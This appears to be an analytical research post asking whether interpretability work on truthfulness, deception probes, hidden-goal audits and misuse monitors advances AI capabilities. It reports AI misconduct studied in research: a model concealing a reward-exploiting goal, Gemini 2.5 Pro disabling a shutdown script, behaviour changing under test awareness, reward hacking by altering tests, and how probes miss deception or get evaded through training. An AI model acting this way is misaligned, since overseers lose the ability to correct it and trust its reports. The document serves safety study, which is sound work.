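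*Features as Rewards* is therefore a poor example of a pure safety project making models stronger. *Representation Engineering*, which targeted honesty, is a better one. But Baker also expected targeted research to have few uses outside its target. The probes in *Features as Rewards* had a very narrow target, yet the method could have uses well beyond it.

### A reward for other tasks that are hard to check

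The case for wider use starts with cost. Each training step needed 32,768 grades, and Gemini's web search cost $35 per thousand requests. Over 300 steps, that comes to

32,768 × 300 × $35 / 1,000 = $344,064

The probes took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 per processor-hour, or about $3,818, which makes each grade roughly 90 times cheaper than one from Gemini. The calculation omits the cost of the Gemini labels used to train the probes, as well as all costs of grading with Gemini beyond the search fees.

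A grader is useful only if it teaches the model something that the labels alone would not. To test this, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma directly on the labelled corrections and retractions. With the monitoring probes running, false claims fell by 39 percent, compared with 58 percent when Gemma was trained with the grader. Without the probes, Gemma made no fewer false claims than before. This comparison rests on a single training run, but the gap is wide. In an earlier version of the project, they also used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward, and Gemma hallucinated more afterwards.

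The same four steps could be applied to tasks other than factual accuracy. A developer would need a model whose activations already track success at the task, and enough expensive grades to train a probe. The probe could then grade millions of attempts. Because the probe has to learn from existing grades, the method would help more with work that is expensive to grade than with work that no available grader can judge.

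The team's next two targets are sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and needlessly long code and reasoning. Sycophancy is a safety problem. But shortening a model's reasoning without making its answers worse would directly reduce the cost of running it, so this would be capability spillover by any definition.

#### Related methods in 2026

Several other teams used internal activity to train models in 2026, most of them to improve reasoning. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a small probe predicts how much reward a model is likely to earn on a given problem. Training can then favour attempts that do better than predicted, while an ordinary checker still determines which answers are right. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) is closer to Goodfire's approach. Its reward model, which has only about 46 million parameters,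 grades a model's reasoning from that model's internal activity and attention patterns. The argument for this is that different internal processes can produce the same text, and a grader that sees only the text would have to reward them equally. *Right Makes Might* (2026) describes a method that rewards correct attempts for resembling one another internally.

Goodfire has also tried a related idea outside language. It worked with the company Radical AI on a model that proposes new materials, and added a feedback loop from the model's internal activity. This produced about 30 percent more viable candidates in the target range.

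Rewards based on a model's internals do not always work. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. Their probe was extremely good at recognising correct solutions. Using it to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, but using it as the reward lowered accuracy by about 25 points, because the model learned to imitate stylistic features that had accompanied correct answers. Multiplying the probe's score by the result from a real checker prevented the collapse, but a developer with a real checker has much less need for the probe.

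*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a similarly disappointing result for a robot-control model. Choosing actions by features from a sparse autoencoder produced much higher internal rewards, but the robot succeeded no more often.

The arithmetic project differs from Goodfire's in ways that could explain the opposite results. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a far smaller model and read the activity of the model as they trained it, while Goodfire read a frozen copy and added separate checks on the text. Two experiments aren't enough to tell which difference mattered. But they show that a probe's accuracy before training doesn't reliably predict whether it will keep working when used as a reward, so a developer can't assume that success with hallucinations will carry over to other tasks.

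#### How much credit truthfulness research deserves

The resemblance between these methods and *Features as Rewards* does not show that one led to the others. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared in the same month as Goodfire's paper, lists several earlier attempts to get rewards from a model's internal activity. Developers were also looking for easily obtained rewards elsewhere. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines methods that reward a model for being confident in its answers. These methods require no probe and no research on truthfulness.

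Truthfulness research contributed earlier to the idea of using a model's internal activity as a reward. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced a method for answering yes-or-no questions from that activity alone. They found a direction for truth by requiring the model's answers to be logically consistent, and showed that models often represent the right answer while writing a wrong one. A probe must be able to detect that right answer to be useful as a reward. But a probe for whether a sum is correct relies on the same fact about models, so a team interested only in arithmetic could have discovered it. Truthfulness research probably led to internal rewards sooner, but other research could likely have led to them too.

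## Has research on detecting deception and hidden goals advanced capabilities?

Research on truthfulness can raise a model's scores because users want correct answers from any model, but they have no everyday use for a detector of lies or hidden goals. If Baker's claim is right, research on these detectors should have advanced capabilities less than almost any other work in the field.

A detector usually only reads a model's internal activity or its conversations. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make that model more capable. Detection research could advance capabilities only if people reuse the detector or the tools behind it, or if the detector makes it easier for developers to release or run models.

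### The audit of a model with a hidden goal

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden goal. Chatbots are often trained with a reward model, a second network that grades their answers, and they can learn to exploit its biases. The researchers taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about a list of supposed biases and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others on the list too, so it had apparently learned the general goal of earning high grades, regardless of what its users needed. It refused to reveal this goal when asked.

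Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and the training data search tool were key to success.

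This audit therefore depended partly on general-purpose tools, but other audits have depended on them less. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. Success rose to 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many texts for the suspect model to continue. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little, and steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent. If prompting remains the best way to audit models, auditors will have less reason to develop general interpretability tools that others could use to improve capabilities.

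Neither project aimed to test whether its methods could help anyone build a better model. Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether their test models had become worse at following instructions, but this shows only whether the added behaviours damaged those models. The method most plausibly useful for improving capabilities is another of Anthropic's auditing agents, which writes and runs tests for a chosen behaviour. In 88 percent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A developer could ask a similar agent to write tests of programming skill, although the results would depend more on the agent's own abilities than on interpretability.

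### Probes for deception

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried a simpler method in 2025. Its team of four, led by Goldowsky-Dill, included Hobbhahn, Chan's co-author. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) explain and re-examine the method in *Did you lie?* The researchers gave a model simple factual statements, each with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and recorded the activity at one layer. They then found the weights w that best separated the two groups. To judge a new response, the probe computes

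score = average over the response's tokens of (w · activity)

Goldowsky-Dill's team tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, in situations such as one where the model conceals insider trading. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. In a role-playing test, they reported that the probe caught 96 percent of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had calculated this threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

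The probe did much worse on models that had learned to lie through training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models, including some that treated the user as female but said they didn't know the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's method scored 0.85 when the underlying models were instructed to lie, but only 0.52 on the models trained to lie.

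Newer probes have narrowed this gap. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 conversations in *Telling FIBS* (2026). Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that compares a model's activity across tokens and layers. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one was lying. The probe distinguished their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. On a set of agent tasks, the best probes also detected hidden sabotage slightly better than a language model that read the agent's actions (AUROC 0.987 versus 0.977).

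However, a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive cases at a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent at a threshold that flagged 1 percent.

Early deception probes may have produced few capability gains partly because they were unreliable. Hobbhahn and Chan had suggested a similar explanation for interpretability in general, which they said wasn't yet useful for much. If a probe can't reliably distinguish lies from honest answers, a developer can't use it as a reward either. Probes that work on hidden goals date only from late 2026, so there has been little time for anyone to find other uses for them.

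Apollo's probe gave other developers little they didn't already have. It is a linear classifier, and researchers had been applying those to the internals of neural networks since at least 2016. The transformer probe is more novel, and someone could train it to detect something other than lies. Goodfire has already used hallucination probes as a training reward, so developers could plausibly use deception probes the same way. But a reward for not lying would mostly get the model to state what it already knows, as truthfulness research did.

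### Monitors in commercial models

Companies have gone further with probes that detect dangerous requests. These probes are a less clear example of safety research than deception probes, because a model with no bad goals of its own can still help a criminal. But they target one specific danger and are the best test of what happens when companies put safety probes in commercial products.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so it can miss a short request inside a long document. If ten consecutive harmful tokens score 1 each in a prompt of 100,000 tokens and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.0001. The team's chosen probe instead uses the highest average within any window of ten tokens, which here is 1. It also learns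 to give some tokens more weight. This probe missed 3 percent of attacks in long prompts, while the simple probe missed 99 percent.

Kramár and colleagues combined missed attacks and false alarms into one error rate, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic:

| Classifier | Weighted error, percent |
|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 6.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 |
| Chosen probe | 2.64 |
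| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 |

The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as querying Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers sent Flash only the 8 percent of prompts for which the probe's result was uncertain, the combination did better than either alone, though the margin of error was wide. Google DeepMind used the findings to put probes into its public Gemini products.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate language model. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it refused 0.05 percent of requests. Testers made roughly 198,000 attempts to get past it over about 1,700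 hours and found one serious weakness.

Both teams measured detection, false alarms and compute use. Cunningham and colleagues also used GPQA Diamond, a general science benchmark, but only to measure how much certain attacks make a model's answers worse.

Much of the design of these monitors came from capabilities research. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried attention-based probes and used AlphaEvolve, the company's system for improving programs with language models, to search for better probe designs. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a monitor for Reflection AI's model Beam. They chose a small recurrent network but also tested Mamba-2. The original Mamba's design drew on the induction head test, so interpretability research had helped a line of architectures that was later tested for use in a safety tool.

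### Has anyone looked for capability uses?

The projects differ in what someone else might take from them:

| Project | General tools it used | What the researchers measured | Most plausible capability use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal audit | Sparse autoencoders, data search, prompting | Whether auditors found the goal | Agents that write tests of any ability |
| Apollo's deception probe | Linear classifier | Lies caught, false alarms | Reward for stating what the model knows |
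| Gemini monitor | Attention, automated program search | Missed attacks, false alarms, cost | Inexpensive grader for long texts |
| Claude monitor | Linear classifier, language model | Successful attacks, refusals, cost | Inexpensive grader for text as the model writes it |

None of the uses in the last column seems to have produced a stronger model so far. A probe that only reads a model's activity can't improve that model's answers. Other developers may have reused the methods, but nobody appears to have studied this systematically, so the lack of known cases may be only weak evidence for the claim.

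The field doesn't treat the question as a priority. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues divide the risks of mechanistic interpretability into false confidence, failures in deployment, malicious exploitation and wasted resources, with no separate heading for capability gains. The obvious follow-ups to the audit and the deception probes are about safety, but a search of the safety literature would mostly find safety uses even if the research had also advanced capabilities.

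A comparison with induction heads provides some evidence, even without a proper search. Within 21 months of their discovery, the developers of H3, Hyena and Mamba had all publicly acknowledged the influence of interpretability work. The hidden-goal audit and Apollo's deception probe are now about that old, and no developer of a stronger model seems to have credited either. Researchers had no obvious reason to hide such an influence, so the lack of credit slightly supports Baker's claim. This evidence would be stronger if induction heads were typical of general research, but most findings about general mechanisms have had no such influence either. Companies may also reuse a method without publishing anything about it.

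A better test would take safety papers and general-mechanisms papers of similar age and prominence, and check whether the capabilities papers that cite them use their methods. It would miss secret uses but apply the same standard to both kinds of research.

### Earlier releases and cheaper monitoring

A reliable monitor might let a company release a stronger model sooner. If the company won't release the model until it can limit misuse, having the monitor three months earlier could let it release the model three months earlier.

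The production monitors aren't a clear example of this. Anthropic tried its new system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, when people were already using the model. The company also had older classifiers that used text instead of internal activity. Without the new system's probe, it would probably have kept paying for a more expensive safeguard.

A smaller company might instead release its model without close monitoring. Alfano and colleagues say that checking each step of an agent's work with a second language model is often impractical because of the cost and delay. A cheap probe would make such a release safer but not earlier, since it would speed up a release only if the company would otherwise have waited.

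Audits can also delay releases, because they may reveal a problem that the company has to fix. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4's alignment before releasing it, with help from its auditing agents. It has since tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit on five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage work inside the company. If an audit finds nothing, managers may feel able to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

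The effect on running costs is easier to measure. Anthropic's original classifiers added 23 percent to the computation needed to run a model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system needs only 3.5 percent as much extra computation as their version of the older one. If that version also added 23 percent, the new system adds

0.23 × 0.035 ≈ 0.008, or about 0.8 percent

The new system also refuses only 0.05 percent of requests, down from 0.38 percent with the original classifiers. Most people who send requests are not trying to build weapons, so the model has become slightly more useful to its customers.

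Alfano and colleagues found that their monitor reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6 percent, but the monitor required an extra graphics processor. If a copy of the model otherwise ran on eight processors, a ninth would add 12.5 percent to the hardware. The cost of a probe therefore depends heavily on how a company runs it. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a system that runs monitoring separately from text generation, so a slow probe loses some data instead of delaying the answer.

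Cheaper monitoring advances capabilities only in a limited sense. A company that insists on monitoring saves money by replacing an older safeguard with a cheaper one, but running the model without a monitor would still cost less.

### Using a detector to choose training data

Detectors could affect capabilities more directly if developers used them during training. Alfano and colleagues suggest that their probe's scores could serve as a training signal. In Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues had already shown how to use a detector of unwanted traits to select training data.

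A persona vector is a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues described a trait in words and had a language model write instructions that encourage or discourage it. They then calculated

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Their main examples were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To screen a training example, they measured how far its answer lay along the trait's vector and subtracted the same measurement for the model's own answer before training. For instance, if the example scores 3 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 1, the difference is 2, and training on the example will probably make the model more sycophantic. In their experiments, training on data with large differences produced more of the unwanted trait, so a developer could remove such data beforehand.

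The researchers used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to measure how their steering methods affected ability. Subtracting a persona vector from a finished model's activations reduced the trait but could also lower the MMLU score. Adding the vector during training worked better, with little or no drop in the score. Because the vector already pushed the model towards the trait, training changed the weights less in that direction. This is evidence that developers can control a trait without losing much general ability, but not that doing so improves ability. The published results on data selection report only how strongly the trained models displayed each trait, so they don't show the effect on general ability.

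Later researchers have mostly used the vectors to study or control unwanted behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes two ways of training a model on the same seven false facts, and uses eight persona directions to compare the training texts. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two sets of texts for every fact. *SYNC* (2026) uses evil, hallucination and sycophancy as test cases for a method of controlling several traits at once.

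A developer could also apply this method to a useful trait by describing careful reasoning instead of sycophancy, calculating a vector and keeping the training examples that score highest. If the resulting model reasoned better, a method for detecting bad character would have led to a clear capability gain. It might not work, because the vector could capture the style of careful reasoning without the skill. Yeung and Ramaswamy's model failed in a similar way when it learned to imitate the stylistic features of correct arithmetic.

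### The worry about situational awareness

Casper worried that research on situational awareness would help others produce it, and another commenter replied that studying behaviour would help them just as much. Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, so someone could presumably steer a model in the opposite direction. But that would probably make the model suspect a test everywhere, including in conversations with real customers, while situational awareness requires telling tests from real use. A developer could improve that ability by training a model on labelled examples of both, without examining its internal activity, which supports the reply to Casper.

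Interpretability would add more if a model recognised tests without mentioning them. A probe could then detect awareness that behavioural tests miss, and a developer could in principle reward the model for that awareness. Developers also have a commercial reason to try this, since an agent that understands its tools, permissions and situation can do more useful work. Casper's worry is therefore most plausible for a detector used as a training signal, and much less plausible for research that only describes when awareness appears.

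## Does the distinction hold as interpretability methods mature?

The study of induction heads is easy to distinguish from Apollo's deception probe, partly because the two teams used different tools. Researchers now often use the same tool to study both general mechanisms and safety properties. Many have also changed how they choose projects, and some want to train models using readings of their internal activity. These changes could make a project's target less useful for predicting how others will use its results.

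### One method for arithmetic and hidden goals

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explained individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps between a prompt and an answer. They drew and tested each graph in four stages:

1. They trained a second network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. It has 30 million features.
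2. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer.
3. They dropped the weak links and grouped features with related meanings.
4. They suppressed or replaced a group in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one instead. The mechanism is general, because the same feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as tables of astronomical measurements and journal citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model can predict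 the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues then applied the method to the model from Anthropic's hidden-goal audit, which had learned to exploit the supposed biases of the network that graded it. They found a feature that represented those biases. It was active in all 100 short chat prompts but in only one of the same texts without the chat format, so the goal seemed to have become part of the model's assistant character. One supposed bias favoured ending a poem with a verse about the poem. Suppressing the feature and a few related ones cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 percent. The model also recommended chocolate in a soup, a habit it had practised directly in training, but most of the influence on that recommendation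 bypassed these features.

Improving attribution graphs to find hidden goals therefore also improves them for studying arithmetic. A developer could still use the two findings differently, because the arithmetic finding describes a computation that the model uses in many tasks, while the hidden-goal finding describes a model that Anthropic altered on purpose. But neither is obviously useful for building a better model, since a developer who wants reliable arithmetic can give the model a calculator.

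The method also has large gaps. It gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because it takes the model's attention patterns as given, a researcher relying on it would not learn how an induction head finds the earlier token, the step H3's designers had to reproduce.

Newer tools are even less tied to a particular target. Barez and colleagues describe language models that learn to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A user could ask whether the other model is hiding something or how it is solving an equation. OpenAI has a tool that ranks features by their causal link to misaligned answers. Its researchers could use many of the top 100 features to steer a misaligned model away from misalignment or a well-behaved one towards it. A developer could presumably supply wrong proofs instead of misaligned answers and look for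 the features behind mathematical mistakes.

Tools that describe a model's internal activity in words may be unreliable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that users can't trace which part of the activity produced an explanation, and that a tool meant to monitor a model's thoughts may describe thoughts the model never had.

#### Does detecting deception require general understanding?

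Bushnaq thought it probably does, in which case choosing a safety target would do little to limit spillover. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives another reason to think so. A model that is scheming, or only pretending to share its developers' goals, may behave exactly like one that isn't. Gao compares testing behaviour to looking for a bug by printing a few values as a program runs. A debugger lets the programmer inspect everything, which can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong.

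The 2026 probes that distinguished lying from honest denials are evidence on the other side, because the researchers trained them without explaining how models lie. But good test scores don't settle the question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, warns that a detector could pass its benchmark by catching only models that plainly admit to lying, and then miss strategic deception.

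One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible. To be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to account for all of the model's detail, because any part left out could hide structure that invalidates the answer. Networks also compensate when researchers switch a part off, so experiments on single parts can mislead.

How well people need to understand a lie detector depends on what they use it for. A probe that catches most lies is useful for picking out suspicious conversations for a human to read, even if nobody knows why it works. But a developer who wants to certify that a powerful model is not deceiving anyone needs some reason to believe the probe has no blind spots, and it is hard to see where that reason would come from without a fairly general account of how the model represents and uses information. The distinction between research on general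 mechanisms and research on safety properties is therefore likely to weaken as the standard of proof rises.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team had been disappointed with progress, and newer models showed behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising tests. The team now measures its work by proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a problem expected with future ones.

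A focused project starts from a safety problem and a proxy task, while an exploratory project starts from curiosity in a promising setting. After a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, the researchers have to look for a proxy task that confirms their insight, and drop the project if they can't find one.

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but it rose to roughly 8 percent when researchers steered against the model's awareness of being tested. The steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

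*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested as an example of a focused project. Yet according to the post, Anthropic's researchers began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. If a forecaster had asked them at the start what they were trying to explain, their answer might have been neither a general mechanism nor a safety property.

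#### What pragmatic projects leave for others to use

The team also recommends exploring how reasoning models work, so the turn follows Baker's advice to concentrate on safety-relevant targets less closely than it first appears. In one project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing before it answers, with the base model its developers had trained it from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could backtrack reasonably well once someone had written "Wait" for it, but it was bad at judging when to do so.

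Venhoff and Arcuschin then let the base model write the solution and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer the base model into backtracking. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. A developer could infer that reasoning training partly teaches a model when to backtrack, and look for a less expensive way to teach that.

The team's investigation of shutdown resistance produced much less that could be reused. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a list of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not use the model's internal activity, and a capabilities researcher could learn at most to write clearer prompts.

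These two cases support Baker's claim, though two cases are weak evidence. Elsewhere in the post, the team says it thinks most safety contributions from interpretability are methods, because findings about today's models may not apply to future ones. If so, safety teams will mostly publish the part of their work that is easiest to use for other purposes, which is less favourable to Baker's claim.

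*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, argues that the field should judge research by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible. That standard would probably favour findings with many uses. It could therefore increase capability spillover as well as safety benefits, unless the people applying it consider what the findings would be used for.

#### The case for ambitious research

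Gao replied within days of the team's announcement. Besides making the debugging argument, he thinks safety methods are more likely to keep working on new kinds of AI if people know why those methods work. He also disputes that progress has been poor. In 2022, researchers explained how a model performs a simple language task using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's group has since explained behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

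The group did this by training new models with few connections, not by analysing existing ones. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that such models will become cheap enough to compete with the leading ones. This part of the ambitious programme studies general mechanisms but for now offers little help in building stronger models, as Casper's point about the cost of interpretable designs would suggest. Its findings could still be useful in ordinary models, as Gao also hopes.

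A commenter on the team's post objected to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes that too many already do. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training specialised AI interpretability assistants instead of building superhuman general AI.

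#### Six orientations

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations. The last column of this table applies the distinction between targets, which is not part of their scheme:

| Orientation | What researchers aim to do | Usual target |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems with partial understanding | Mostly safety properties |
| Ambitious | Explain a model's computation completely | General mechanisms |
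| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form during training | General mechanisms |
| Across time | Predict and control what a model will learn | Either |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Either |
| Automated | Find and explain features and circuits at scale | Either |

Half of the orientations have no usual target, and Barez and colleagues add that researchers can combine them. The "across time" orientation has the most obvious capability uses. Its proponents want to forecast unsafe behaviour before training ends and to intervene before it develops. They build partly on studies of scale such as Chinchilla. Anyone who could forecast from an early checkpoint whether a model will become deceptive could probably adapt the method to forecast its programming ability and stop unpromising runs.

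### Using a model's internals to train it

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out a programme for controlling what a model learns from each training example. At present, developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to see what a model is about to learn from an example, and then choose which parts to let it learn.

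Its illustration is a text in which someone does simple maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the gradient, which is the signal that tells training how to change the model. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, it calculates

share of the lesson = average over tokens of f × (d · g)

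where f is the feature's strength at a token, d is its direction and g is the gradient there. Take an invented text of two tokens. If the pirate feature has strengths 2 and 4, and d · g is 0.5 and 0.25, its share is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. If a maths feature has strengths 3 and 0, and d · g is 0.4 at the first token, its share is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. Such a text would teach piracy more strongly than maths.

Deleting the part of the gradient that teaches pirate talk doesn't work, because training on the data still rewards pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says that other algorithms can select what the model learns without "fighting" the training process. So far its techniques can shape fairly simple behaviour and rewire small circuits.

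Goodfire expects the same approach to bring two benefits. Models would learn from far fewer examples, because a person could explain in words what was wrong instead of giving a single score. A supervising model could also use a written set of principles to select which lessons the trained model should absorb. The first benefit would be capability spillover as soon as it worked, since it would lower the cost of training. Goodfire denies that it is trying to build AI that improves itself, and says it wants to learn from specialised scientific models. But other companies could use a published method differently.

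#### The objection that training spoils the check

Many safety researchers think developers should keep interpretability out of training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called using interpretability in training "the Most Forbidden Technique".

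If training penalises whatever a probe for deceptive thinking flags, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer deceiving or by deceiving in a form the probe misses. Both earn the same reward. If the probe finds nothing after training, the developer can't tell which has happened and has lost the probe as an independent check.

Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a company could run slower ones, including AI agents, once before release. Goodfire reports an encouraging result from its hallucination work: the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. But it concedes that today's most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training taught a model to represent concepts differently, both sets of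 tools could fail at once.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) defends this research without claiming that companies should use the results. He argues that some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as when developers want to know whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He points out that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that nobody has yet shown that internal activity is a worse stand-in than behaviour. He is more worried about developers retraining probes every hundred steps or so, since this could push a model towards activity that no probe can read.

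One commenter on Nanda's post argued that if a method appeared to stop models from cheating, companies would adopt it by default unless someone had already proved that it taught models to hide the cheating. Nanda expected the engineering difficulty to delay adoption, but another commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days.

Byrnes accepts the objection for ordinary language models. His defence covers only a design modelled on the human brain, in which beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. People feel compassion when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so he thinks the brain's reward system must be reading its beliefs. The reward then changes what a person wants but does not directly change the beliefs it reads, so there is less pressure on those beliefs to become unreadable. He later added that if such a system happened to find a deception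 that went undetected, the reward would still teach the system to repeat it. Goodfire's programme concerns networks without this separation, so his defence does not apply to it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, nevertheless calls training on internals the most promising path for today's kind of AI, while warning that it is "dangerous territory".

#### Capability gains from either kind of target

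Nanda guesses that training on internals purely for capabilities would damage auditing less than training on them to make models safe. His example is teaching a model to write code without needless error handling. A developer who did that would have no reason to reward the model for evading a deception probe. So the capabilities training, which Baker would count as spillover, might leave safety tools in better condition than the safety training he would approve of.

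Nanda counts preventing reward hacking as both safety and capabilities work. Reward hacking means earning a high grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by altering a program's tests instead of fixing the program. In a hypothetical example, suppose 100 attempts at programming tasks pass their tests, but 20 of them cheated. A probe flags 15 of the cheats and 4 of the 80 honest solutions. If the developer discards the flagged attempts, 76 of the remaining 81 are honest, which raises the honest share from 80 to 94 percent. Training would then reward real programming more consistently, and the model might well become better at it.

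Unlike the gains from truthfulness research, this could teach the model a new skill. The detector would be a safety tool by the ordinary test because it looks for a form of cheating, though a sceptic could reply that people would want to stop this cheating even in a harmless model, as with hallucinations. A finding about a general mechanism can be useful in the same way. Goodfire's method might use features unrelated to safety to keep the part of an example that teaches maths and discard the rest.

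When developers use readings of a model's internals in training, much of the effect depends on what they choose to reward. The same developer could use work from a team that set out to detect cheating and from a team that set out to explain arithmetic.

### Why a detector may still give less away

There is a good argument that the distinction still holds despite all this, at least for findings. A linear deception probe usually works only on the model it was trained on, so another developer would have to train a new one. The probe shows that the model represents something correlated with deception, and at which layer, but very little about how the model solves problems. The steering direction for Sonnet 4.5's test awareness is similarly specific. By contrast, the finding that a base model can backtrack but doesn't do so at the right times might apply to many reasoning models, and a reader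 could start trying to use it from that description alone, without the original weights.

Potts's list of interpretability's practical successes fits this argument. Besides induction heads, it includes an early method for visualising what image networks respond to, which led to a record-setting image classifier in 2013, and register tokens, which improved vision transformers by giving them spare positions. None of this work began as a search for deception or hidden goals. But Potts was defending the field against the charge that it had produced nothing useful, so he had reason to pick its clearest successes, and he was not comparing general research with safety research. General research had also been going on for much longer.

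The argument is weaker for methods, because the recipe for training a deception probe works for other properties too.

#### If AI systems run the experiments

AI agents already do some interpretability work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists, among the field's successes, investigations that agents can now carry out, and Google DeepMind has used an automated search to design probes. A published hint will probably become easier to exploit, because an agent can read a paper, propose fifty variations and test them using little human time. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

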